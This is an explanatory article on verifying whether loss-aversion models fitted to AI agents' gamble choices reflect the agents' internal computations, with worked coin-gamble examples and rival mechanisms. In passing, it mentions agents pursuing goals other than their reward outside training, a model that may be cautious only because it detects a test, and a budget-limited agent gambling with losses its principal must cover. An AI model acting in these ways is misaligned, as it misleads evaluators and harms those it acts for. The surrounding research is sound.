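# Verifying that a bias-based model of a cautious AI agent matches how the agent decides

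## The behavioural model, the trained agent and the gap between them

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, booking, trading or running code. Most agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Some agents are cautious, meaning they choose the safer, smaller or default option more often than the average pay-off alone would justify. Psychologists and economists have long used formulas to describe this kind of caution in people, and researchers now fit the same formulas to AI agents. Such a formula, called a *bias-based model*, predicts an agent's choices from the value of each outcome and a systematic departure from simply averaging those values, such as giving extra weight to losses.

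The formula can predict the agent's choices well and still misdescribe how the agent makes them. A trained network produces those choices, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to the formula's extra weight. Verifying the match means finding out whether the network does contain such a thing. If it doesn't, a formula that predicted past choices correctly may fail when the stakes, the wording or the network changes.

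### Utility, expected value and bias

Suppose someone offers an agent one toss of a fair coin. Heads gains $120, tails loses $100, and the agent may decline and keep things as they are. The *expected value* of the gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 100 = +10

Declining is worth 0, so an agent that maximises expected value accepts every time.

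*Utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. It need not be proportional to dollars, since a second million may add less utility than the first did. Averaging utilities instead of dollars gives expected utility. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theorem on when expected utility can describe an agent's preferences. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not be circular. Small changes in probability must not cause abrupt reversals, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their ranking. If these conditions hold, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does, and it is unique apart from its scale and starting point. The agent then behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but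 the theorem does not establish whether it actually calculates it.

*Bias* here means a systematic departure from expected-value maximisation. A bias is not necessarily a mistake, since an agent that manages a pensioner's savings may be right to be loss-averse.

The best-known bias-based model is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It counts outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and values them as follows:

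v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss (x < 0)

The exponents α and β, usually below 1, make each further dollar count for less than the one before. The *loss weight* λ is the factor by which a loss counts for more than an equal gain. A second function bends the probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.61, the 1992 estimate for gains, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5% and a 50% chance as about 42%. For a gamble with one gain and one loss, the total value V is the sum of each outcome's value times its weighted probability.

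Experimenters often strip this down. For the coin gamble, let every dollar count the same (α = β = 1), leave the even chance at 0.5, and set λ = 2:

V = 0.5 × 120 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = 60 − 100 = −40

A gamble worth $10 on average now has a weighted value of −$40. The weighted value changes sign at λ = 1.2, the ratio of the gain to the loss. At λ = 2, the gain would have to be $200 for the agent to be indifferent.

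### From values to choice probabilities

People do not answer the same question the same way every time, and neither do language models. The formula therefore needs a rule that turns a difference in value into a probability. The usual one is the logistic rule, which also goes by the names softmax and Boltzmann:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × V))

Here V is the value of accepting minus the value of declining, and s is the agent's sensitivity to that difference. At s = 0 the agent accepts any gamble with 50% probability. As s grows, it more consistently accepts when V is positive and declines when V is negative. With s = 0.05 per dollar, the coin gamble gives s × V = −2 and an acceptance probability of about 12%. Lowering the loss weight λ to 1 and changing nothing else raises the probability to 62%. This 50-point difference is the caution that the loss weight has to explain.

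This is standard practice in research on people. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives* uses the same linear values and logistic rule, with 512 gambles per participant. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* estimates λ differently, by regressing accept-or-reject answers on the size of the gain and the size of the loss. The loss weight, λ, is then the loss slope divided by the gain slope. For the coin gamble, the slopes are 0.025 per dollar of gain and 0.05 per dollar of loss. The regression's intercept captures any tendency to accept or reject regardless of the amounts. An intercept that favours rejection is called a *default bias*. In the coin example, the intercept is zero.

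The parameter names deserve some suspicion. *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* has no separate sensitivity parameter in its choice rule and instead freely estimates the weight on a one-half probability. For even-chance gambles with straight-line values, the two formulas are equivalent, so a sensitivity of 0.05 in one is a probability weight of 0.025 in the other. Answers to these gambles therefore cannot show whether the parameter reflects how consistently a person chooses or how that person treats odds. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the available evidence can narrow it to one value or one mechanism, and these two interpretations are not identifiable from such data.

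A loss weight (λ) of 2 is close to human benchmarks but rare in language models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between even-chance gambles and sure amounts, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. They found λ between 0.88 and 1.59, against human benchmarks of 2.25 and 1.96. In the coin gamble, an agent with λ = 0.88 would accept with probability 69%, and one with λ = 1.59 with probability 27%. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models, partly because of a habit other than loss aversion. Most models took the sure amount when it had the same expected value as the gamble, and prospect theory has enough free parameters to fit that pattern. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports λ near 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), λ was above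 1 for some models and below 1 for others, and the theory did not suit some models' choices at all.

### What training leaves open

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, usually applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The numbers the layers compute for a given input are the network's *activations*. To train the network, developers run it on an example, measure the error in its output, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, repeating this many millions of times. A language model is first trained this way to predict the next word or word fragment in existing text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, often also using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

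Nobody builds a λ into the agent. The error score depends on the agent's output, so any internal mechanism that produces the right output scores equally well. The agent also need not adopt the reward as its goal. Levine points to experiments in which agents pursued something other than what had earned them reward once they were outside the situations they were trained in. Caution might come from cautious human text, from penalties for serious mistakes, or as a side effect of learning something quite different.

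Two networks can produce identical outputs through different computations. Suppose two tiny networks each compute two internal values from the gain G and the loss L in an even-chance gamble. The weighing network computes 0.5 × G and L, which are the weighted gain and the weighted loss at λ = 2, subtracts the second from the first, and multiplies the result by 0.05. For the coin gamble, this gives 0.05 × (60 − 100) = −2. The spread network computes G − L and G + L, then takes 0.0375 times the first minus 0.0125 times the second, which gives 0.75 − 2.75 = −2 for the same gamble. The two networks give the same output for every even-chance gamble, but the most natural description of the spread network has no loss weight. Its output rises with the average outcome and falls as the gap between the outcomes widens.

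*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses two-layer linear networks, which can be solved exactly. In these networks, the same function can arise from different internal representations, and the same representations can serve different functions. Some extra constraints reduce the range of possible representations, in certain cases until they can differ only by a rotation. Larger networks can also behave similarly while differing internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then shared a further 10,000 training steps. Average accuracy was 98.6% for one network in each pair and 98.5% for the other, but the paired networks still disagreed on 2.7% of individual cases, and the measured difference between their internal representations stayed well above zero.

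Even so, training could well give a cautious agent a loss weight, since weighing gains against losses is a compact way to get many gambles right. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes only that a utility function can summarise a pattern of choices without identifying the representation behind it. It also suggests that an internal distinction might reliably steer the agent's actions yet match no category that people have a word for.

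### As-if models and process models

Economists debated the gap between models of behaviour and how people actually decide long before anyone trained a language model. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that theories describing people and firms as maximising something need not have realistic assumptions, so long as their predictions hold up. For example, a formula that assumes an expert billiard player works out the geometry will predict the player's shots, though nobody thinks the player does the calculations. Friedman argued that such formulas succeed for firms because those that stray far from maximising their returns tend to go under, whatever motivates their managers. Training puts comparable pressure on a network, because it keeps whatever scores well.

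An *as-if model* is meant only to predict choices, while a *process model* is also meant to describe the steps that produce them.

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, object that prospect theory is presented as realistic when it is not. Taken literally, it requires a person to transform every probability and every outcome, multiply, add, repeat this for each option and pick the largest total. That is more arithmetic than the expected-value calculation it replaced, and they see little evidence that people do it. They call the development of prospect theory from expected value a "repair program" because theorists kept the weighted average and added a transformation whenever choices contradicted the formula. Extra parameters always improve the fit to data already in hand. On one set of 100 pairs of gambles, prospect theory matched 99% of the majority's choices when its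 parameters were tuned to that set, but predicted 75% with the parameters of the 1992 study. The priority heuristic, which checks one feature of the gambles at a time and has no parameters to tune, predicted 85%.

The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests. The 85% measures predictive accuracy, so it counts against prospect theory by Friedman's own standard. It does not prove that people use the priority heuristic. Friedman insisted that a formula needs a stated range, because the law of falling bodies works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. He also granted that a hypothesis may work for one purpose and fail for another. For example, the assumption that firms collude might predict their prices very well but not whether there is enough evidence to take them to court.

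AI research also makes this distinction. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, separate rational behaviour from rational reasoning and note that researchers mostly assess behaviour because it is easier to observe. Some recent modellers state which kind of claim they are making. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted a utility function and a logistic choice rule to three language models playing games about shared resources. Their model is explicitly an as-if model, since they state that the pattern may arise even if the underlying process neither computes the values nor applies the rule.

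Anyone with access to a network's weights can record every activation, alter one, and run the same decision again. Unlike with Friedman's billiard player, whose internal workings could not be examined, experiments can therefore investigate whether an AI agent decides by the process the behavioural model describes.

### Five grades of match

"The model matches the agent" can mean at least five things, ordered from weak to strong. Each meaning also requires the ones before it.

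1. **Fit.** The formula reproduces the choices from which the tester estimated its parameters.
2. **Prediction.** With those parameters frozen, it predicts choices under new conditions, such as other amounts, odds, wordings or tasks.
3. **Reading.** A tester can read the formula's quantities off the network's activations.
4. **Control.** Changing one of those quantities inside the network changes the choice as the formula predicts.
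5. **No other route.** Nothing else in the network accounts for the caution.

A model can fit an agent's choices without matching how the agent decides. If an agent accepts the coin gamble 12 times in 100, a model with a loss weight of λ = 2 fits its choices, but so does a model with a large default bias and no loss weight.

Prediction is harder to achieve, because a fitted λ may reflect the test as much as the agent. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, measured a λ of 1.09 in GPT-4o, an older model, when it had no research paper to draw on. Adding the abstract of a study that reported strong loss aversion in people to its prompt raised λ to 1.79. For the coin gamble, that rise corresponds to a drop in acceptance from 57% of offers to 19%. In people, behaviour can also vary while λ stays the same. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles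 Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, concede to their critics that λ is the same across groups who saw different ranges of gambles if it is estimated only on the gambles common to all groups. But the groups accepted those same gambles at very different rates, which prospect theory does not predict.

Nottingham argues in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* that such instability is a reason to give up on utility functions for language models. Nottingham borrows a distinction between strong preferences, which survive reasonable changes of wording and context, and weak ones, which show up in averages but flip when conditions change. Nottingham also argues that a model's outputs are partly random, but this is a weak objection because the logistic rule allows for randomness. The more serious objection is that preferences flip with context, though this is a matter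 of degree. Abels and colleagues found that models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others, while preferences estimated from standard questionnaire-style tasks did not consistently predict play in the games.

Even perfect prediction of an agent's choices gives little evidence about the inside of its network. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showing that if an agent with a known utility chooses well across a wide range of altered environments, its choices are enough to reconstruct a causal model of its environment. The theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents that model. When the agent's goals and beliefs are both unknown, many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

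Reading a quantity from a network's activations can mislead a tester. In the coin gamble, at even odds and λ = 2, the weighted loss is 2 × 0.5 × 100 = $100, the same as the loss stated in the offer, so a tester who finds "the weighted loss" in the activations may have found only the stated loss. Changing the odds separates the two. At a one-in-four chance of losing, the weighted loss is $50 and the stated loss is still $100. The spread network from the toy case also passes a reading test, since half the difference between its two internal values, (220 − 20) / 2, recovers the loss. A quantity that can be read may also not affect the decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in a simple grid world, starts from the observation that what researchers can decode from a network need not be what controls its behaviour.

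Controlling the loss weight inside the network tests whether the network uses it. If the network holds a loss weight of 2 and uses it, setting the weight to 1 should raise acceptance of the coin gamble from 12% to 62%. A rise to only 25% would mean that the tester had changed something relevant but had not found the quantity in the formula. Researchers call it causal abstraction when a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions.

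Even after a successful test of control, the same network might also have learned to decline any gamble with more than $1,000 at stake. Every test at $100 would match the formula's prediction, but at $5,000 the agent would still be cautious with the loss weight neutralised. To reach the fifth grade, a tester has to neutralise the modelled quantity over the whole range of cases that matter and find no remaining caution.

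How much of this someone needs depends on what they want to do. Comparing two agents on one fixed set of gambles requires only fit. A firm that wants to forecast how often its purchasing agent will turn down a deal needs prediction under conditions like those the agent will meet, and can ignore the inside of the network, as Friedman would. Live monitoring, which uses an internal quantity to warn of a coming refusal or a sudden loss of caution, also requires reading. The quantity need not affect the decision, provided it keeps tracking it. A developer who wants to turn the caution up or down by editing the network needs control.

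Removing the caution completely requires the fifth grade, because any second route to caution would bring it back. A safety argument also requires the fifth grade if it relies on the loss weight being the reason an agent will refuse a dangerous gamble it has never faced. Proposals to train AIs to be risk-averse come close to needing such an argument.

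## List the other mechanisms that would produce the same caution

An agent that accepts the coin gamble 12% of the time may have a loss weight of 2, but other computations produce the same rate. Verification starts by listing these alternatives, because a test can only support the loss-weight explanation over alternatives that predict a different result.

### A default bias and a pessimistic belief

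Consider an agent with a default bias and no loss weight. The bias is easiest to state in *logits*, the units of the score that the logistic rule turns into a probability. If the agent counts gains and losses equally, the coin gamble scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 logits. A default bias of 2.5 logits brings this down to −2, exactly where the loss weight puts it:

Loss weight: 0.05 × (0.5 × 120 − 2 × 0.5 × 100) = −2

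Default bias: 0.05 × (0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 100) − 2.5 = −2

The two agents also match on other gambles. For an even-chance gamble with loss L, the loss weight takes an extra 0.025 × L off the score and the default bias takes off 2.5, so the two reductions are equal when the loss is $100, whatever the gain. A tester who held the loss at $100 and raised the gain from $120 to $300 would see both agents accept equally often at each gain.

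A pessimistic belief is harder to tell from a loss weight. Suppose a gamble pays G with probability p and costs L with probability q = 1 − p. The odds of losing are q/p. A pessimistic agent multiplies these odds by λ, so it believes:

chance of losing = λq / (p + λq)

chance of winning = p / (p + λq)

It then works out an ordinary expected value, with no extra weight on losses:

value = (pG − λqL) / (p + λq)

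The numerator is the loss-weighted value. The denominator is positive, so dividing by it cannot change the sign. The pessimistic agent and the loss-weighting agent therefore accept and reject the same gambles with one gain and one loss, at any odds and stakes, provided that declining is worth 0. On the coin gamble with λ = 2, the pessimistic agent believes it has a two-in-three chance of losing and values the gamble at −40 / 1.5, or about −$27.

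At a sensitivity of 0.05, a value of −$27 gives an acceptance rate of 21%, not 12%. But the tester has to estimate the sensitivity from the same choices. For even-chance gambles the denominator is always 1.5, so a sensitivity of 0.075 makes the two agents' acceptance rates identical on all of them. At other odds the denominator changes, and the rates differ even though the verdicts are still the same.

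A developer who wants less caution would treat these two agents differently. Good evidence about the true odds should correct the pessimistic agent's estimate, but it would not change the behavior of an agent that already believes the coin is fair and counts losses double.

### Caution that comes from the agent's situation

An agent may also be cautious because a loss has consequences that the tester left out of the sum. Suppose the agent holds $100 and must stop operating if it loses that money, and that it expects to earn a further $100 if it keeps going. Losing the toss then costs it $200:

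0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × (100 + 100) = −40

This agent maximises expected value, yet it values the gamble exactly as an agent with λ = 2 would. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi survey other behaviour that breaks the usual standards of rationality but is optimal in its setting.

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) works out the general case. The agent's state S is a whole number, such as the cash a firm has left. At each step the agent picks one of two actions. The safe action changes S by a fixed amount Δs. The risky action adds Δw with probability p and otherwise changes S by a negative amount Δℓ. If S reaches 0 or less, the process ends for good with a fixed value V_cat, which is zero or negative. Chen calls this an absorbing catastrophe.

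The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that its reward at each step is simply the change in S. A discount factor β, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best achievable value of each state, V*(S), satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

V*(S) = max { Δs + βV*(S + Δs), p[Δw + βV*(S + Δw)] + (1 − p)[Δℓ + βV*(S + Δℓ)] }

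Here the first expression is the value of playing safe and the second the value of the gamble. Chen then compares how much value a loss removes with how much a win adds:

λ*(S) = |V*(S) − V*(S + Δℓ)| / |V*(S + Δw) − V*(S)|

In the main example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and the catastrophe is worth −100. Although the risky action gains more on average, the agent takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would end the process. Further away, λ* settles at about 2.23, almost the same as the human benchmark of 2.25.

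Chen derives a formula for that plateau. With r as the size of the loss divided by the size of the win:

λ̄ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where z lies between 0 and 1 and solves β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1

In the example, r is 1.25 and z is about 0.60, which gives 2.23. The larger loss adds little, since equal-sized wins and losses at the same odds still give 2.14. The formula fitted the plateaus in 343 simulated environments with an R² of 0.999.

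Chen solved the model for 495 configurations. The agent played safe near the catastrophe when both actions gained on average. In the 69 configurations where both actions lost on average and the risky one lost more, the agent always gambled in the states nearest the catastrophe, because playing safe would only have delayed certain ruin. Prospect theory predicts a similar reversal, with caution over gains and risk-taking over losses, but attributes it to how people value outcomes.

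Solving the equation requires knowing the odds, so Chen also trained an agent that did not know them. It used tabular Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-run value in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. After 500,000 training runs, the learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 when the actions gained on average and at 1.00 when they lost. The same zones of caution and gambling appeared, although the agent was given no loss weight and its table of estimates did not contain one. Training an agent on ordinary rewards can produce caution that looks like loss aversion, as long as failure ends the run.

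The resemblance between 2.23 and the human figure is much weaker evidence. Chen warns that λ* is a ratio of state values, not an estimate of the psychological loss weight. In the region where λ* is 2.23, the agent always takes the gamble, so a tester who fitted a loss weight to its choices there would not recover 2.23. For equal-sized wins and losses, λ* also rises from 1.55 when the chance of winning is 55% to 4.34 when it is 80%. The caution near the edge is better supported, though Chen's model has only two actions and one kind of resource, and the learning agent used a table rather than a neural network.

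A shortage of resources can also make an agent reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that play a limited number of rounds with a budget that cannot fall below zero. Such an agent ignores any part of a loss beyond its budget. If it has $40 left and faces the coin gamble in its last round, it counts the $100 loss as $40 and values the gamble at 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 40 = +$40. The person it acts for may have to pay the other $60.

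Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget maximises expected reward. With a small budget and the same goal, it tends to protect its survival when many rounds remain and to take risks when few do.

They also tried a small game on five language models, all of them now old. Each model started with $1 and could choose a silver coin that always paid $1 or a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal chance. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, choosing gold first gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose gold in the three-round game and silver in a ten-round one. When prompted to answer quickly, they chose silver even with three rounds. The two models without reasoning always chose silver. The paper presents these few prompts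 as an illustration and makes no statistical claim. Still, if the pattern held up, a tester's estimate of λ would depend on the number of rounds and the time allowed for thinking, even if how much a loss mattered to the agent stayed the same.

### A lean towards rejection before weighing the amounts

Psychologists have already had to separate several sources of caution in people. Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia (2020), in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, did so with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total begins at a starting point and drifts up or down until it reaches an upper threshold, where the person accepts, or a lower one, where the person rejects. For an even-chance gamble, the average speed of the drift is:

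drift = a + g × G − l × L

The loss weight is l/g. The constant a is a fixed bias in the valuation, and a negative value favours rejection. The third possible source of caution is the starting point. If it is nearer the lower threshold, the person leans towards rejection before looking at the amounts. This is called a *pre-valuation bias* in the paper.

This model predicts the same choice probabilities as the logistic rule when the starting point is neutral. If the agent starts closer to one threshold, a tester who fits only the logistic rule may mistake that starting bias for something else. Suppose the agent in the coin example counts gains and losses equally and has no fixed bias in its valuation. If it starts 84% of the way from neutral to the rejection threshold, the model's standard formula predicts that it will accept 12% of the time.

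Response times help separate these explanations. With a neutral starting point, the model predicts that acceptances and rejections of the same gamble take equally long on average. A starting point closer to rejection makes rejections faster than acceptances, because the total has less far to travel. Neither a loss weight nor a fixed bias in the valuation can produce that difference.

Zhao and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments and found that the pre-valuation bias greatly improved the model's fit and predicted the pattern of response times. The bias also reflected people's expectations about how attractive the gambles would be, and the experimenters could change it without changing the valuation. They conclude that several mechanisms produce what researchers usually attribute to λ alone. This casts doubt on some earlier neural evidence. In one influential imaging study, researchers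 correlated neural activity with how often people rejected gambles and concluded that the brain regions involved encode λ. If some rejections come from the pre-valuation bias, the same activity might reflect that bias.

Another drift-diffusion study, *Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias* (Clay, Clithero and colleagues, 2017), divided participants in a card-gambling task into three groups by loss aversion. The most loss-averse group had a slower drift, but the groups did not differ in starting point. A starting bias shared by all participants would not show up in that comparison, so the result is compatible with a strong average bias. It is harder to reconcile with *Using Computational Models to Understand the Role and Nature of Valuation Bias*, which cites recent studies as showing that the pre-valuation bias explains more of the variation in individual rejection rates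 than the other mechanisms do. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict, since participants in Clay and colleagues' study did not know the odds, while those in Zhao and colleagues' study saw even-chance gambles with stated amounts.

The timing evidence is hard to apply to AI agents, because a language model that answers in one word does the same amount of computation whether it accepts or declines. But an agent could well have the same lean toward declining, since an instruction at the top of its prompt may incline it that way before any amounts appear.

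### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

Testing a larger set of gambles would distinguish some of these mechanisms. The default bias and the loss weight, for example, make different predictions whenever the loss isn't $100. But some uncertainty would remain even if the tester knew what the agent would do in every situation.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a decision maker into two parts. A *reward function* scores the outcomes, and a *planner*, which contains all the decision maker's rationality, mistakes and biases, turns that reward function into behaviour. Together they produce a *policy*, which specifies an action for every situation. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output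 the same policy whatever the reward function is.

For the cautious agent in the coin example, all of these descriptions give exactly the same choices on every gamble:

- The agent values every dollar equally, but its planner counts losses double.
- The agent's reward function counts lost dollars double, and its planner maximises that reward perfectly.
- The agent prefers losing money and especially dislikes avoiding losses, but its planner always picks the option it likes least.
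- The agent is indifferent to every outcome, and its planner is a fixed set of habits.

The predictions are the same whether the doubling is in the planner or the reward function, but the difference matters to someone who wants to correct the agent's mistakes. Removing the doubling from the planner helps the agent get what it values, while removing it from the reward function changes what the agent values.

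Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description would not select a sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description (its Kolmogorov complexity). Applying the planner to the reward function always yields the policy, so no description can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed-habits description adds almost nothing to the policy, so it is close to this minimum. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes only a few extra instructions, so describing an agent that fails to get what it wants is about as simple as describing one that succeeds. They argue that a sensible description is more complex than these absurd ones because it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Measures that also count running time do not fix the problem.

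The last step is an informal argument that relies on human biases being intricate. It is weaker for an agent whose whole rule is "count losses double", because a sensible description of that agent is also short. But the description with both signs reversed is just as short, so we still cannot use simplicity to choose between the two. The result also assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are easy to write.

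Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function, together with enough data, will determine the rest. People evidently make such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Earlier work inferred preferences and biases together by deciding beforehand which kinds of bias to look for, such as short-sighted planning.

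In the coin example, assuming that the agent prefers more money to less rules out the reversed description, and assuming that it believes the coin is fair rules out pessimism. Each assumption needs its own evidence, though. If a tester infers a loss weight of 2 by assuming the agent's beliefs are accurate, that estimate is no more reliable than the assumption.

Examining the agent's internals can supply some of that evidence, as a poker example in the same paper shows. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and stays in. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, because Alice wants the money. Another estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half, because Alice wants to flatter Bob by letting him win. Both algorithms lead her to call in this hand.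 Reading the algorithm would reveal her motive if the variable called "chance of winning" really holds that chance. A neural network's activations have no such labels, so a tester has to establish what each one represents.

### What competent behaviour does reveal

An agent's behaviour reveals more if a tester can assume that the agent is competent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that good decisions across many altered environments reveal a causal model. The proof assumes that the utility function is known and that the agent's decision does not alter the environment. It works by changing the environment in known ways and finding the point at which the best decision switches.

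In the coin gamble, for example, suppose the tester forces tails on a certain fraction of tosses and tells the agent the fraction. A risk-neutral agent should accept if the overall chance of heads is above 100/220, or 45.5%. If it stops accepting when the tester forces tails on one toss in eleven, its behaviour implies that the untouched coin lands heads half the time. Richens and Everitt extend this procedure to whole networks of causes, including causes the agent cannot observe. For a perfect agent, the reconstructed network is exact in almost all environments. For a slightly imperfect one, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall in its performance.

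The assumption about utility is essential. An agent with λ = 2 accepts only once the overall chance of heads reaches 200/320, or 62.5%, so the tester would have to force heads on a quarter of the tosses. If the tester wrongly assumed the agent was risk-neutral, they would conclude that it expected the untouched coin to land heads only 27% of the time. They would be mistaking a loss weight for a pessimistic belief, and they couldn't detect the error from the switching point alone.

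Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. Suppose an agent can handle any goal made up of as many as n successive sub-goals, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each change in its environment to within:

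error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) with goals of up to 51 steps, the error in its estimate of a 50% chance is at most 10 percentage points. Doubling even odds means treating a 50% chance of losing as 67%, an error of 17 points. An agent that planned with that belief would fail some of those goals too often to meet the requirement, so broad competence in an environment is evidence against this much pessimism there. The evidence is weaker for rare disasters. The permitted error on a 1% chance is about 2 points, so a highly skilled agent could still treat the disaster as three times as likely as it is.

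Richens and colleagues ran an experiment in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents, environments the agent only partly observes, and settings with randomness.

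Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned the probabilities, so their theorem does not help with a test made up of single gambles. They also point out that finding a world model in a policy does not show that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could have an accurate model of the coin and still decline a bet on it out of habit.

### A working list of rivals

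Three more mechanisms would produce the same caution. One is a curved utility function, such as one that values the agent's total budget by its logarithm. If the agent has $136, the coin gamble would leave it with $256 or $36. The average of the logarithms of those amounts is the logarithm of $96, so the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of $40. Zhao and colleagues restate the economist Matthew Rabin's well-known objection to explaining human caution this way. If curved utility alone made people reject an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, they would also have to reject every even-chance gamble with a $100 loss, however large the gain. Rejecting all those gambles would be absurd for someone with ordinary savings, but not for an agent that judges outcomes against a small task budget.

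The agent may instead compare each amount with others it has seen. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* tests a theory in which an amount's value depends on its rank among recent amounts. If gains have been spread evenly up to $400 and losses up to $200, each extra dollar of loss raises the rank twice as much as an extra dollar of gain, which has the same effect as a loss weight of 2. Four experiments that varied these ranges produced loss aversion, indifference between gains and losses, and the reverse of loss aversion.

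The last mechanism is aversion to spread, which can match a loss weight on every even-chance gamble, as it did in the toy spread network. Under each mechanism below, the agent accepts the coin gamble 12% of the time.

| Rival mechanism | What the agent computes | Setting that gives 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Default bias | Expected value, then a fixed push towards declining | A push of 2.5 logits |
| Starting lean | Expected value, added up from a start near rejection | A start 84% of the way to the rejection threshold |
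| Pessimistic belief | Expected value with inflated odds of losing | Odds doubled, sensitivity 0.075 |
| Ruin avoidance | Expected value, including earnings lost if the agent has to stop | $100 of future earnings |
| Curved utility | Average logarithm of the total budget, converted to dollars | A budget of $136 |
| Range comparison | Rank of each amount among those seen before | Gains up to $400, losses up to $200 |
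| Spread aversion | Expected value minus a penalty on the gap between outcomes | Sensitivity 0.075, penalty of 0.0125 logits per dollar of gap |

Some rival mechanisms have no natural formula. A language model may follow numerical conventions learned from text about gambles, or it may contain a mechanism that refuses unless something overrides it. It may also be cautious only because it detects that it is being tested.

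Several mechanisms can operate at once. An agent with a loss weight of 1.5 and a default bias of 1.25 logits also accepts the coin gamble 12% of the time. A tester who found a loss weight inside the network would therefore still have to estimate how much of the caution it causes.

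## Choose behavioural tests that separate the candidates

Every mechanism listed so far would make the agent accept the coin gamble 12% of the time, so collecting more answers to that gamble would not narrow the list.

### Pick the offers, then fix the predictions

To find better offers, the tester writes each rival model as a formula, fits its free parameters to one set of answers, and calculates the acceptance rate it predicts for each of a large pool of new offers. The most useful offers are those on which the predictions differ most.

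Before running the tests, the tester writes down what each candidate model predicts and which result would count against it. The tester then keeps the parameters fixed and scores the models only on the new answers. The record should also allow for a result that no candidate predicts, because the candidates may not include the true mechanism.

The choice of offers matters even when there is only one formula to estimate. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with stated average returns and standard deviations. An algorithm selected the questions from 13,596 usable pairs of 170 portfolios. It used a rule called D-optimality, picking one pair at a time to reduce the joint uncertainty about the formula's parameters as much as possible. In the coin example, that rule would steer a tester away from keeping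 the loss fixed at $100, because the tester then couldn't distinguish the loss weight from the default bias.

The order of the options can also affect the choice. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means treating them alike. If a model leans towards the first option by 2.5 logits and a tester always lists "decline" first, the result looks exactly like a default bias. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and took half the difference between the two scores. The subtraction cancels a lean towards one label, which is the same both times, but keeps a preference for one portfolio, which changes sign.

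### Multiply the stakes by ten

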